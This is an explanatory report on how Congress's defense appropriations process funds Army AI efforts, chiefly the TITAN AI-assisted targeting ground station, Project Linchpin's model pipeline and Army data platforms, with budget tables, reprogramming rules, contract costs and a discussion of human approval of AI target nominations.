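# The House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee and Army AI Programs: TITAN, Project Linchpin and Army Data Platforms

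## How the House defense subcommittee funds an Army program

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense (HAC-D) drafts the House version of the annual bill that funds most of the US military. Ken Calvert, a California Republican, chairs it. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, is the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. With each bill, the subcommittee drafts a report that lists the funding for each program and includes instructions to the Pentagon on how to use it.

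Three Army AI efforts depend on that process. TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a vehicle-mounted ground station, built by Palantir, that uses AI to find and recommend targets from sensor data. Project Linchpin is the Army's attempt to build a shared pipeline for developing, testing, delivering and updating AI models. The Army's enterprise data platforms combine records from across the service so that staff can search and analyse them. Each effort is funded through a line, or part of a line, in tables with hundreds of entries, rather than through its own bill.

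The subcommittee held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions between February and June 2025 while preparing its fiscal year (FY) 2026 bill, according to House Report 119-162, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025). A fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends. The full Appropriations Committee votes on the subcommittee's draft and formally issues the bill and the report. Other appropriations acts pay for military construction, family housing and nuclear warheads.

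Congress also writes a second large defense bill each year, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write this bill, which sets policy and authorizes programs up to stated amounts, but the money comes from the appropriations act. The House version of the FY2026 NDAA would have authorized $882.6 billion, the amount the administration requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Appropriators can provide less than the authorized amount or put the money elsewhere.

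### From request to law

A program's yearly funding process starts with the budget request, the amount the President asks Congress to provide. The Pentagon breaks the request into numbered lines, with research and development in the R-1 table and procurement in the P-1 table. TITAN's production money, for example, is line 78 of the FY2026 P-1, in the Other Procurement, Army account.

The House subcommittee examines each line and proposes an amount, called the House mark, which may be equal to, above or below the request. The full committee votes, and then the House. The Senate's defense subcommittee, under Chairman Mitch McConnell and Ranking Member Chris Coons, reviews the same lines and proposes its own amounts, the Senate marks. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences line by line and publish the results in a joint explanatory statement, which accompanies the final bill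 through passage and the President's signature.

For FY2026 that document is the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's copy of the joint text. Its tables give the requested and final amounts for each line, with a short reason for every change. Similar totals can hide several changes. For the Army's night vision line, the request was $211.056 million and the enacted amount was $211.569 million, but negotiators made three changes. They cut $8.987 million because they judged some manufacturing of a binocular goggle to be "ahead of need", and added $5 million for the same type of goggle and $4.5 million for a laser target locator.

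The law itself is much less detailed than these tables because it appropriates money by account. Other Procurement, Army, the account that includes TITAN, received a single sum of $9.413 billion for FY2026. The amount for TITAN's line, about 2.5 percent of that sum, appears in the joint statement's table, so how binding that document is matters a good deal to any single program.

### Three kinds of money

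Each account also limits what its money can buy and how long the Army has to commit it. Research and development money pays for design, prototypes and testing. Procurement money buys finished equipment. Operation and maintenance money covers running costs such as repairs, fuel and civilian pay.

The Army has one year to commit FY2026 operation and maintenance money, two years for research and development money, and three for procurement money, according to the account titles in the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). FY2026 operation and maintenance money therefore closed to new commitments on 30 September 2026, while procurement money from the same act stays open until 30 September 2028. A program such as TITAN can draw on two kinds of money in the same year, with one budget line for engineering work and another for the vehicles. Software fits these categories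 less easily because the Army keeps developing it after soldiers start using it. The Army has asked Congress for more flexible funding.

### The force of report language

Committee reports and joint statements contain report language, meaning directions and comments outside the text of the law. A committee may use it to demand a briefing, ask for a strategy or criticize a program office. The Pentagon has a strong practical reason to comply because the same subcommittees will write its next spending bill.

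In the FY2026 joint statement, negotiators gave House Report 119-162 and Senate Report 119-52 the same weight as the joint statement itself, unless it provides otherwise. If the House subcommittee told the Army to do something in June 2025 and the negotiators never mentioned it, the instruction therefore stood when the act became law. When the negotiators wanted a different result, they wrote it into the statement. For example, on Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, they replaced the House language and kept a related Senate passage on air and missile defense.

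Money that Congress adds has firmer protection. A program increase is an amount above the request that the Pentagon may spend only on the purpose named in the table. The negotiators directed that such increases go out through competition or to programs that have won competitive awards before, so a member who secures an increase with one company in mind cannot assume that the company will receive it.

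Every increase is also a congressional special interest item, as is any specific cut or any sum the negotiators provided "only for" a purpose, such as the $500 million for the solid rocket motor industry in the FY2026 agreement. The Pentagon must carry each item at its stated amount on DD Form 1414, the baseline against which Congress measures later movements of money. In the night vision line, the Pentagon lists both additions separately and notes that it needs Congress's approval to reduce them and cannot move the money elsewhere during FY2026 except to execute it properly. A note beside the cut bars the Army from using its ordinary discretion to restore the money.

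Part of this protection is statutory. Section 8006 of the defense act limits reprogramming of the increases in the tables, and section 4 of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, the larger law that contains the defense act, covers the explanatory statement. A $6 million increase can therefore be harder for the Army to reprogram than $6 million inside a large line that Congress funded as requested.

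### Moving money during the year

Plans change after a budget becomes law, and reprogramming lets the Pentagon move money from one line to another. Small movements need no permission. For procurement and for research and development, the Pentagon needs prior approval once the total moved into or out of a line exceeds $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less:

$$\text{threshold} = \min(\$15\text{ million},\; 0.20 \times \text{line amount})$$

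The two limits meet at a line of $75 million. Above that size the dollar limit governs, and below it the percentage does.

TITAN has both procurement and development lines. Its enacted FY2026 procurement amount is $236.314 million. Twenty percent of that is $47.3 million, so the lower $15 million limit applies, and the Army can move about 6 percent of the line without asking for approval. The enacted amount for TITAN's main development line is $44.273 million, so the threshold there is 20 percent, or about $8.9 million.

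The limits are cumulative. If the Army takes $5 million out of the development line in March and another $5 million in June, the second move brings the total to $10 million and needs approval. The limits also apply to the line receiving the money. If the Army wants to move $12 million into TITAN development from another Army development line worth $500 million, it must ask Congress. It could take that much from the larger line without approval, but the amount exceeds the limit on additions to TITAN's line.

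The defense appropriations subcommittees and the Armed Services Committees of both chambers receive these requests, so Calvert's subcommittee keeps some control over the money long after the House has voted. It has less control over operation and maintenance money, where the general limit on moving funds between budget activities is $15 million, with no percentage test. The Army's "operating forces" activity alone held $38.6 billion in FY2026. The Army can move money far more freely within such an activity than within a single procurement line, although appropriators set tighter limits on money leaving a few readiness and training groups.

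### The calendar from FY2025 to FY2027

None of the last three budget years followed the standard order. For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that extends earlier funding in place of a new regular appropriations act. It was the first time the military had spent a full fiscal year under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committees gave the Pentagon line-by-line tables through a consultation that the resolution required, and later documents take their FY2025 "enacted" amounts from those tables.

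The House subcommittee had to write its FY2026 bill before it had a full budget request. The House Appropriations Committee (2025) released the subcommittee's draft on 10 June 2025 and filed its report, with a total of $832.0 billion, six days later. In the report, the committee complained that "the lack of a full budget proposal" had hampered its work. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* explains that the House tables had no column for the FY2026 request and instead compared each recommendation with the FY2025 amount. An increase in those tables is therefore an increase over the previous year, and may still be less than the Army wanted.

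A budget reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, also gave the Defense Department $156.2 billion outside the annual appropriations process. The final FY2026 tables have a separate "Mandatory" column for the portions that the Pentagon had assigned to particular budget lines. A comparison between years can change considerably depending on whether it adds that column to the enacted amount.

The House passed its FY2026 bill on 18 July 2025 by 221 votes to 209, and the Senate committee took up its own version, S. 2572, on 31 July. Neither had become law when the fiscal year began on 1 October, so funding lapsed. A continuing resolution then ran from 12 November to 30 January 2026. Section 102 of that resolution (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 37*) barred the Pentagon from starting production of items that Congress had not funded for production in FY2025 or earlier. Such a restriction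 can do more harm than a small budget cut to a program about to move from prototypes to production. After another short lapse, the President signed the full-year act, Public Law 119-75, on 3 February 2026, with defense as Division A (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Army then had less than eight months left in the fiscal year to commit its one-year money.

Work on FY2027 began closer to schedule. House appropriators released a bill of about $1 trillion on 10 June 2026 (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), and the full House committee approved it on 24 June by 34 votes to 27. By August, all of the four House and Senate defense committees except Senate appropriators had marked up the Pentagon's plans (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). The Senate committee's draft bill is dated 15 November and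 labeled for use "in preparation for markup", so its line amounts are draft Senate marks (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee released the last five of its FY2027 bills the next day, with a defense total of $1,072.7 billion, almost identical to the request (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

As of 5 December 2026, there is no full-year FY2027 defense appropriations act, and the government is running on a stopgap continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had completed the 12 annual spending bills by the end of November and that another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome. The administration has reportedly suggested an extension to 31 March, while some Democrats prefer one that ends in February.

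Even the extension is still under negotiation. On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the stopgap with the NDAA and other year-end bills, but the parties had not agreed on a full-year defense total (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Rosenberg (2026) reported the next day in *Quote of the Day* that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, had rejected the combined package and that Speaker Mike Johnson had said he would prefer a separate vote on the NDAA.

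Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Bills that have not become law by then expire. Negotiators could still start from the June 2026 House marks, but a full-year bill would have to be reintroduced and passed by the new House, with a Democrat chairing the subcommittee.

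## TITAN, the Army's AI-assisted targeting ground station

The delay to the FY2027 bill comes as TITAN moves from prototypes into production. The Army ordered its first eight production systems in September 2026. It has requested $368.672 million for procurement in FY2027, up from $236.314 million enacted for FY2026 and nothing in FY2025.

The Army wants TITAN because its long-range missiles can reach much farther than its troops can see. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, argued in March 2023 that long-range fire requires long-range targeting, which requires what the Army calls deep sensing, according to DefenseScoop's *Army realigns funding for TITAN, its next-generation ground station for deep sensing* (2023). The Army also expects TITAN to take over the functions of older ground stations, including the Tactical Intelligence Ground Station.

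### From sensor data to a target

TITAN takes in data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. This includes geospatial intelligence (images and other information tied to a location) and signals intelligence (information from intercepted radio and radar emissions). Targeting analysts work in the TITAN vehicle or one beside it, so they can move with the units they support.

Software on the vehicle then sorts the data. Major Dell Barnes, an Army product manager, compared the analyst's task to looking for one particular needle in a large basket of needles (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). In his analogy, the AI filters out the irrelevant needles and leaves those that share the characteristics of the one the analyst wants. Project Linchpin is one intended source of the models that do this sorting.

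The software also fuses the data, meaning it links reports from different sensors about the same object. Suppose an aircraft detects radar emissions from a wooded area and a satellite image shows three vehicles parked there. Either report alone is weak evidence of an air defense battery, but together they are much stronger evidence.

By Barnes's account, TITAN presents the more probable candidates as target nominations, and an analyst approves or rejects each one. Approved targets go to "fires", the Army's term for units that can strike them, such as artillery and missile units. A commander then decides whether to attack.

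### Human in the loop and human on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the next step until a person approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, it continues by itself within set limits while a person watches and can intervene.

Barnes used the second phrase, telling reporters that there "will always be a human on the loop". But he added that the analyst would always be "the approving authority of the target being sent to fires", which describes a human in the loop. If the analyst never responds, the target isn't sent, whereas an on-the-loop system would send it unless the analyst objected.

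Both phrases can be accurate if they refer to different steps. The approval step has a human in the loop, but the filtering before it does not. Barnes said that ten years ago an analyst would have had to examine every needle in the basket. Now the software discards most of them first, and no one approves each discard. An analyst can prevent a mistaken strike by rejecting a bad nomination, but someone would have to go back to the underlying data to find an enemy launcher that the software had filtered out.

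The value of the approval also depends on how much time the analyst has. In ten minutes, an analyst can check the original images and signals for three nominations, but may have to trust the ranking for sixty. The Army is buying TITAN partly for speed, so time pressure is likely to grow as the system gets better at producing nominations.

Barnes's description also does not specify how the Army enforces the approval step. The software could block any target that lacks an analyst's approval, or Army procedure could require soldiers to wait for that approval. A software block would be harder to bypass under pressure, although the Army could still change it in an update.

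### Advanced and Basic versions

The Advanced version is mounted on a medium tactical truck, has more room for antennas and computers, and can receive data directly from satellites. The Basic version is lighter and more mobile, and the Army designed it for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored successor to many of its Humvees. Basic has no direct satellite downlink but can still get some data from space sensors, according to *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army* (Albon, 2025).

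The Army first expected to buy 11 prototypes, six Advanced and five Basic, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Two Variants Of TITAN Intelligence Ground Station*. It settled on 10, five of each, when it chose Palantir over the defense contractor RTX in March 2024. An early system went to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state that year for testing and soldier feedback. In March 2025, Palantir announced it had delivered one system of each version.

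Soldiers who used the prototypes wanted TITAN to fit on a wider range of vehicles. The Army responded by fitting the Basic equipment to the Infantry Squad Vehicle – Utility, which is lighter still. By late August 2026 Palantir had delivered all ten prototypes: five on medium trucks, three on Joint Light Tactical Vehicles and two on the squad vehicle, Barnes said.

The September 2026 orders cover four Advanced and four Basic systems, to be delivered over about 18 months. Palantir leads a production team that includes L3Harris and Sierra Nevada Corporation. Anduril, a defense technology company, builds the hardware in Costa Mesa, California, according to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026). Anduril's work includes the power and cooling systems that keep the computers running in the field.

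### The Army's account of the 2026 exercise

The Army tested TITAN in the summer of 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise in the Mojave Desert. Officials told reporters the system's AI had combined geospatial and signals intelligence to make targeting more accurate. They said TITAN vehicles spread across the training area shared data through Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting systems on a battlefield network, and could together cover more targets. Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager for the Army's intelligence systems and analytics, said units were able to nominate targets and act on them.

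This is useful evidence that the equipment can work with the Army's prototype command network outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about its accuracy. The officials' account, as Lawrence reported it, gave no rate of false nominations or missed targets and no comparison with analysts working without the AI. Exercise organizers usually know where the simulated enemy is, so they should be able to calculate such figures.

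Lipscomb was also vague about what needed improvement. He mentioned tactics and procedures, and asked how the Army could change its culture so that units would accept and process what the technology produced. That suggests the Army has not yet decided how far soldiers should rely on the nominations. This is a harder problem than connecting the vehicles, because soldiers must trust the nominations enough to act on them quickly, but not so much that analysts check them less carefully.

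Palantir's Caleb Royster told Axios that TITAN had gone through "a tremendous amount of testing", but the company has an interest in the result. Findings from the Pentagon's operational test office or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would carry more weight because neither runs TITAN or profits from it. In the FY2026 joint explanatory statement, appropriators addressed weapons buying in general, supporting faster delivery but warning the Pentagon to consider cost and performance as well as speed, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

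### From development to procurement

The Army originally planned to start buying TITAN earlier. Its 2022 budget documents projected $298.9 million in procurement for FY2024, but the FY2024 request contained none. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service had learned much about TITAN since preparing its FY2023 request and needed the money for prototypes. Congress had already accepted a similar change for FY2023, when the authorization and appropriations acts moved TITAN money from procurement to research and development.

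The move kept TITAN in a rapid prototyping program, an acquisition route that lets the Pentagon build and test a system with fewer of the usual preliminary steps. The Army then estimated that this phase would cost $486 million in research and development funds from FY2022 to FY2026.

TITAN has two development budget lines. The smaller, for advanced development, funds early work on components and prototypes. The larger funds engineering and demonstration of the complete system. The amounts below come from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and two FY2027 documents, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026). The administration uses "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Department of Defense.

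| Fiscal year and type of amount | Procurement ($ million) | Main development ($ million) | Advanced development ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FY2024 actual | None requested | 128.784 | 10.626 |
| FY2025 enacted | None | 149.112 | 4.317 |
| FY2026 request | 236.314 | 44.273 | 3.092 |
| FY2026 enacted | 236.314 | 44.273 | 3.092 |
| FY2027 request | 368.672 | 35.769 | 4.123 |

House marks appear in the House committee's own reports, not in the Pentagon's tables. The tables show that main development funding fell by 70 percent between FY2025 and FY2026, while procurement funding rose from nothing to $236.3 million. Procurement made up 83 percent of the $283.679 million enacted for TITAN in FY2026 and makes up 90 percent of the $408.564 million requested for FY2027.

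The Army has not settled on a final design, so development continues on a smaller scale. Lipscomb said the Army hoped to begin another rapid prototyping phase soon to try different configurations and means of transport. Because the Army is buying vehicles while still changing them, early systems may need refitting later. It seems to accept that risk to get equipment to units sooner.

The three lines may also understate what the Army has spent on TITAN. In 2023 DefenseScoop reported that some of TITAN's research money came through low Earth orbit satellite efforts. The R-1 has a separate line for an Army satellite capability of that kind, with $17.063 million in FY2026 and a request for $319,000 in FY2027. The R-1 does not divide this line between TITAN and other work, so none of it belongs in TITAN's total without more detail from the Army.

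### What Congress changed

The Army requested $157.0 million for TITAN's main development in FY2025, according to *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD*, a page from HigherGov, a company that compiles government budget data. Congress enacted about $7.9 million less, a 5 percent reduction. The budget line ended the year at exactly the enacted amount, so the Army made no net transfer into or out of it.

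The full-year continuing resolution limited how the Army could spread its FY2025 money across programs. In Congress' *Project Level Adjustment Tables* (2025), lawmakers told the Pentagon to follow existing guidance on reprogramming and congressional special interest items.

For FY2026 Congress provided exactly the requested amount on all three TITAN lines, although the defense bill as a whole was $8.4 billion above the President's request. Additions and cuts within a line can offset each other, as they did in the night vision budget, but that is unlikely here because all three lines match the request. TITAN's FY2026 money therefore probably falls under the ordinary reprogramming limits, without the extra protection that a program increase would bring. The P-1 and R-1 show no money for TITAN from the 2025 reconciliation law.

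The delay in passing the FY2026 budget may have mattered more for TITAN than the amount of funding. The winter's stopgap law probably barred the program from starting production, because it had no procurement money in FY2025 and the Army had requested none in FY2024. The Army placed its production orders about seven months after the full-year act became law. But it was still receiving and testing prototypes during that period, so the stopgap may not have caused the whole wait.

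A stopgap poses a different problem in FY2027 because TITAN has now had a year of procurement funding and the Army wants 56 percent more. Axios reported that more orders should follow during the fiscal year. The Army can use any leftover FY2026 procurement money for those orders, but it cannot count on the increase until Congress passes a full-year act.

The House committee reported the FY2027 bill on 26 June 2026 with House Report 119-715, according to LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the committee proposed $3.2 billion less in discretionary funding for a selection of weapon systems than the Pentagon had requested. That figure combines many programs, so it does not show that the committee proposed cutting TITAN.

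### Contract values and the cost of a system

A contract value is the amount the Army agrees to pay a company, or sometimes the most it could pay. An appropriation is the money Congress makes available for a purpose. Adding the two would usually count the same dollars twice.

Palantir's 2024 agreement was worth $178.4 million. It covered ten prototypes and the "integration of new critical technologies", according to Defense Daily. The Army pays for prototypes with development money, so payments under the agreement overlap with TITAN's development appropriations. The agreement averages $17.8 million per prototype, but that includes development work the Army should not have to repeat for every later vehicle.

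Giangreco (2026) reported in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production* that the September 2026 orders are worth $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril. The orders amount to 81 percent of the FY2026 procurement appropriation. If the Army paid for them entirely from that appropriation, about $44 million would remain for other TITAN purchases.

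Dividing the orders by eight gives an average of $24 million per system. Because the orders mix two versions, the average is not the price of either. If A is the price of an Advanced system and B the price of a Basic one, and the orders pay for nothing else, then:

$$4A + 4B = \$192\text{ million} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A + B = \$48\text{ million}$$

An Advanced system would cost $33 million if a Basic one cost $15 million, or $28 million if a Basic one cost $20 million. The total alone is not enough to tell which is closer. It may also include one-time production startup costs, or leave out equipment that the Army supplies itself. The average is still a reasonable measure of the cost per vehicle for this small first batch under these two orders.

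The September average is a poor guide to the cost of a full fleet. An earlier Army notice described a production contract worth up to $1.5 billion for nearly 100 systems, according to Defense Daily's *Army's TITAN Production Deal May Be Worth $1.5 Billion*. At slightly more than $15 million each, those systems would cost well below the September average. Larger orders or a fleet with more Basic systems could lower the price. The notice may also cover different equipment and services.

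The Army has not committed to a fleet size. Officials have estimated 100 to 150 systems, according to Albon. At $24 million each, that would cost $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion, before operating costs and later upgrades. The FY2027 procurement request of $368.7 million would buy about 15 systems at the same price. The P-1 lists quantities for items such as rocket launchers but not for TITAN, so Congress cannot tell from that table how many systems the Army expects to buy.

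## Project Linchpin and the Army's other AI development lines

TITAN's software can find only what its models are trained to recognize, and those models go out of date as an enemy changes its equipment and tactics. The Army created Project Linchpin so that TITAN and other programs would not each pay for their own model pipeline. Linchpin is harder to follow through the budget than TITAN because the Army's research table has no line under that name.

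The Program Executive Office for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors introduced Linchpin in autumn 2022. Its early aims included data security, openness and modular AI, according to *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. A modular design would let the Army replace one company's model or testing tool without rebuilding everything else. The program office hoped to award the first contracts as early as spring 2023.

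Linchpin's partners include Army Futures Command's AI Integration Center, the Army's research laboratories and the Pentagon's central data and AI office, according to European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025). By April 2024 its product lead was Bharat Patel, who presented the program with Colonel Chris Anderson, then the project manager for intelligence systems and analytics (Patel and Anderson, *Project Linchpin*, 2024). The same project office manages TITAN.

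### From raw data to a working model

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, are the tools and routines for training, testing, deploying and monitoring models. Suppose the Army wants a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images. Staff first collect images, mark the launchers in them and set some images aside for testing. If the training and test data contain pictures of the same launcher taken a minute apart, the model can score well by remembering the scene. Separating the images by place and date reduces this problem.

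During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the marked images. Engineers need to record the data, code and settings they used. Otherwise they may be unable to reproduce the model or work out why a new version performs worse.

Testing then measures how the model does on images it has not seen. Two common measures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all detections}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all real targets}}$$

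An accurate test can still give the Army the wrong idea of how useful a model will be if targets are rarer in the field than in the test. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, 100 contain a launcher. The model flags 110 images and is right about 90 of them, so its recall is 90 percent and its precision is 82 percent. Launchers are much rarer in the field. If only 20 of 10,000 images contain one, and the model makes errors at the same rates, it will find 18 launchers and raise about 222 false alarms. Its precision falls to 7.5 percent, and a TITAN analyst has to reject about 12 bad nominations for every good one.

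Delivery means getting the approved model onto a fielded system. Engineers may have to shrink it to run on a vehicle's computers, connect it to the existing software and complete a security review. They also need a way to restore the previous version if the new one fails.

After that, someone has to monitor the model, because an enemy can repaint its launchers or build better decoys. When analysts reject a detection, they identify a false alarm that engineers can add to the training data. Analysts never see the launchers the model misses, so the Army would have to send a sample of the discarded images to human reviewers to find them. Engineers can then retrain the model, but they must test the new version before delivering it, since fixing one error can introduce others.

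A shared pipeline can save the Army from paying several contractors to do the same work and lets one office apply the same tests to every model. But a bad dataset or security flaw could affect many systems at once. The case for Linchpin depends on whether its testing is good enough to justify that risk.

### A new name and an overlapping project

Linchpin's future as a separate program became uncertain in October 2025. Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the program executive office, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools". Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army also planned to consolidate it under its next-generation network. Chaney did not expect the Army to give up the capability, but that does not guarantee that Linchpin will keep its staff, budget or separate office.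 It is unclear whether the Army has completed the change.

Another Army effort, Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of AI), now does some of the same work. It brings in technology companies to work on three problems, one of which is delivering AI models to tactical units (Song, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*, 2026). The other two are the Army's internal business processes and the supply chain for its own factories and depots. Deputy Under Secretary David Fitzgerald leads ARIA, which the Army launched publicly in March 2026 (U.S. Army, *Harnessing AI for the future*, 2026).

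This overlap makes the budget harder to interpret. If the Army spends less under the name Linchpin next year, it may have cut the work, renamed it or moved part of it to ARIA or the network program. Congress would need a breakdown of spending by task to know which of these happened.

### Where Linchpin's money sits

Because Linchpin has no research line of its own, any research money the Army requests for it must be in lines with other titles. One relevant line is TITAN's main development line, which funds an MLOps platform that draws on Linchpin, alongside other engineering work. The R-1 does not show how much of the line goes to the platform. Adding the whole line to Linchpin's budget would greatly overstate it, but leaving the line out would miss some closely related spending.

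The Linchpin name does appear once in Congress's FY2026 Army research table, in a line called Lethality Advanced Technology. The Army requested $13.232 million for that line, and Congress enacted $51.232 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's copy of the joint explanatory statement lists four additions, which account for the whole $38 million difference:

- $25 million for a remote electric submersible vehicle
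- $6 million for Project Linchpin
- $4 million for drone manufacturing and workforce development
- $3 million for packaging, handling, storing and transporting munitions

Linchpin therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the enacted line, while the submersible accounts for almost half.

The Linchpin money came from the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed $47.232 million for the line, including the full $6 million. A database from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense shows no House amount for Linchpin. The drone manufacturing money came from the House, and the Senate committee did not propose it.

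The $6 million may be for the Army's AI pipeline or for another project with the same name. The tables list only "Project Linchpin", with no description. The database tags the money as an unfunded priority of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, meaning the under secretary wanted it but the President's budget did not include it. That official does not run the Army's pipeline, and a weapons technology line is an odd place to fund one. If the money is for another project, Congress named no FY2026 research increase for the Army's Linchpin.

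Whichever project it is, the $6 million addition is a congressional special interest item, so the Pentagon cannot reduce it without Congress's approval. The Army can also fund the project with money it requested in other lines. It has until 30 September 2027 to commit the $6 million. The protection does not extend to later years, and the Army does not have to request another $6 million for FY2027. Staff hired with a one-year addition may lose their jobs when the money runs out.

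### The three AI-titled research lines

The Army has three research lines with "artificial intelligence and machine learning" in their titles. They cover successive stages of research, from basic science to technology that the Army can demonstrate.

| Research line | FY2026 request ($ million) | FY2026 Senate mark ($ million) | FY2026 enacted ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic research | 7.012 | 7.012 | 17.012 |
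| Technologies (applied research) | 13.745 | 13.745 | 13.745 |
| Advanced technologies | 20.487 | 37.487 | 37.487 |
| **Total** | **41.244** | **58.244** | **68.244** |

Congress increased the total by $27 million, or 65 percent. Of that, $10 million is for a "center for extreme events in structurally evolving materials", in the basic research line. The center's stated subject is materials, and the table lists no amount for AI within it, though its researchers may well use machine learning. Without the center, the increase is 41 percent. The Senate committee proposed no increase for the basic research line, so the center came from the House or from the final negotiations.

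The other $17 million has a clearer connection to AI, and all of it was in the Senate mark. It consists of $7 million for "AI cognitive decision aids" and $10 million for "multi-domain kill chain automation". A decision aid might rank a commander's options or point out information an officer has missed. A kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, attacking it and checking the result, so the $10 million could support work similar to TITAN's. The table does not show which steps the Army would automate or where a person would have to approve the next one.

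### Why AI spending is hard to count

The FY2026 Army research table has 14 additions with "AI" in their names outside the three AI-titled lines. They total $58.05 million, compared with $17 million of AI-related additions in the AI-titled lines. The largest of the 14 is $10 million for a "virtual AI network for ground units", in a line for soldier lethality technology. Another $8 million is for AI in munitions, and $6 million is for generative AI to help counter drones.

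One of the smaller additions is $3 million for the Army AI integration center, which shares its name with a Linchpin partner. Congress put the money in the line for basic research on electronic warfare, so someone searching only for "Linchpin" or for lines with AI in their titles would not find it. The money may support work that Linchpin later uses.

A search for "AI" also misses some relevant additions. Congress added $12 million for "kill chain automation" against small drones in the Army's air and missile defense line. Its wording nearly matches that of the $10 million addition in the AI-titled line, but neither the entry nor its line mentions AI. Another $5 million is for software-aided target recognition on ground vehicles, a common use of machine learning. Two additions, $17.5 million for lightweight vehicle structures and $5 million for power electronics, mention machine learning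 but not AI. The Army may be using machine learning to design these parts, with no AI in the finished vehicle.

The Department of Defense's reprogramming baseline for the Army's operation and maintenance account lists increases of $10 million for "AI integration" and $12 million for AI-enabled data analysis at the Combined Arms Center (written as "combined Army center" in the document). These increases could pay for using AI tools in everyday work, including on data the Army already holds.

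The FY2026 total depends heavily on which of these items one includes:

| What is included | FY2026 enacted ($ million) |
|---|---:|
| AI-titled research lines, without the materials center | 58.244 |
| The above, plus AI-named additions in other research lines | 116.294 |
| The above, plus the two operation and maintenance additions | 138.294 |
| The above, plus the addition named for Project Linchpin | 144.294 |
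| The above, plus all three TITAN lines | 427.973 |

None of these totals reliably measures Army AI spending. The smaller ones omit AI work that the Army requested inside ordinary program lines, and the largest includes TITAN's trucks, antennas and cooling equipment. The table is more useful for checking other people's figures. If an official says Army AI spending has doubled, for example, the first thing to check is whether both years' totals include the same lines and additions.

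### The House item on night vision

The House Appropriations Committee included only two written items in the Army research section of its FY2026 report. One, "VAS AI/ML Optimization Program", concerns visual augmentation systems, such as night vision goggles. The committee argued that AI could spare soldiers from adjusting this equipment by hand during combat. For instance, software could change the brightness and contrast automatically when a soldier runs from a dark street into a bright room.

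The committee "supports and encourages" an Army review of AI-assisted imaging and signal processing for this equipment, but despite its title, the item creates no program and sets no funding level or deadline. The committee also requested no report on the goggles, so the Army could carry out the review, or decide against it, without having to tell Congress. The other item, on a training center at Fort Johnson in Louisiana, is much firmer. The committee directed the Army to report within 90 days of the act on the center's partnerships with universities.

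The item does not mention Linchpin, although a shared pipeline could help with this kind of model. Engineers would need to test the model in smoke, rain and sudden glare, and make sure it ran quickly on a small battery. Even a split-second delay between a soldier's movement and the image could make the goggles harder to use.

For FY2026, Congress added $4.5 million to a night vision development line for "AI-enabled tactical intelligence", the same amount as in the Senate mark. Because the money is a program increase for that purpose, the Army cannot simply use it for the review that the House committee encouraged.

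## Army data platforms and the rules on software money

The Army's data platforms are even harder to trace through the budget than Project Linchpin, because many offices buy the software, each with its own funds. The best-known platform, Army Vantage, runs on Palantir software and combines records about the Army's people, equipment, supplies and accounts.

### What Army Vantage does

The Army used to keep these records in more than 160 separate databases, according to the U.S. Army Reserve. Suppose a general wants to know which battalions could deploy next week. One database lists the soldiers, another shows which vehicles are broken, and a third tracks spare parts. Without a shared platform, staff have to request data from each and combine it by hand. Some of it may be out of date by the time they finish.

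A data platform regularly imports records from source databases. Software then matches entries that refer to the same thing, such as a truck that one database lists by serial number and another by its unit's label. Administrators decide who can see which records. Staff can search the combined data or build dashboards and applications for others to use. If the software counts one truck twice, every dashboard that uses the count will be wrong.

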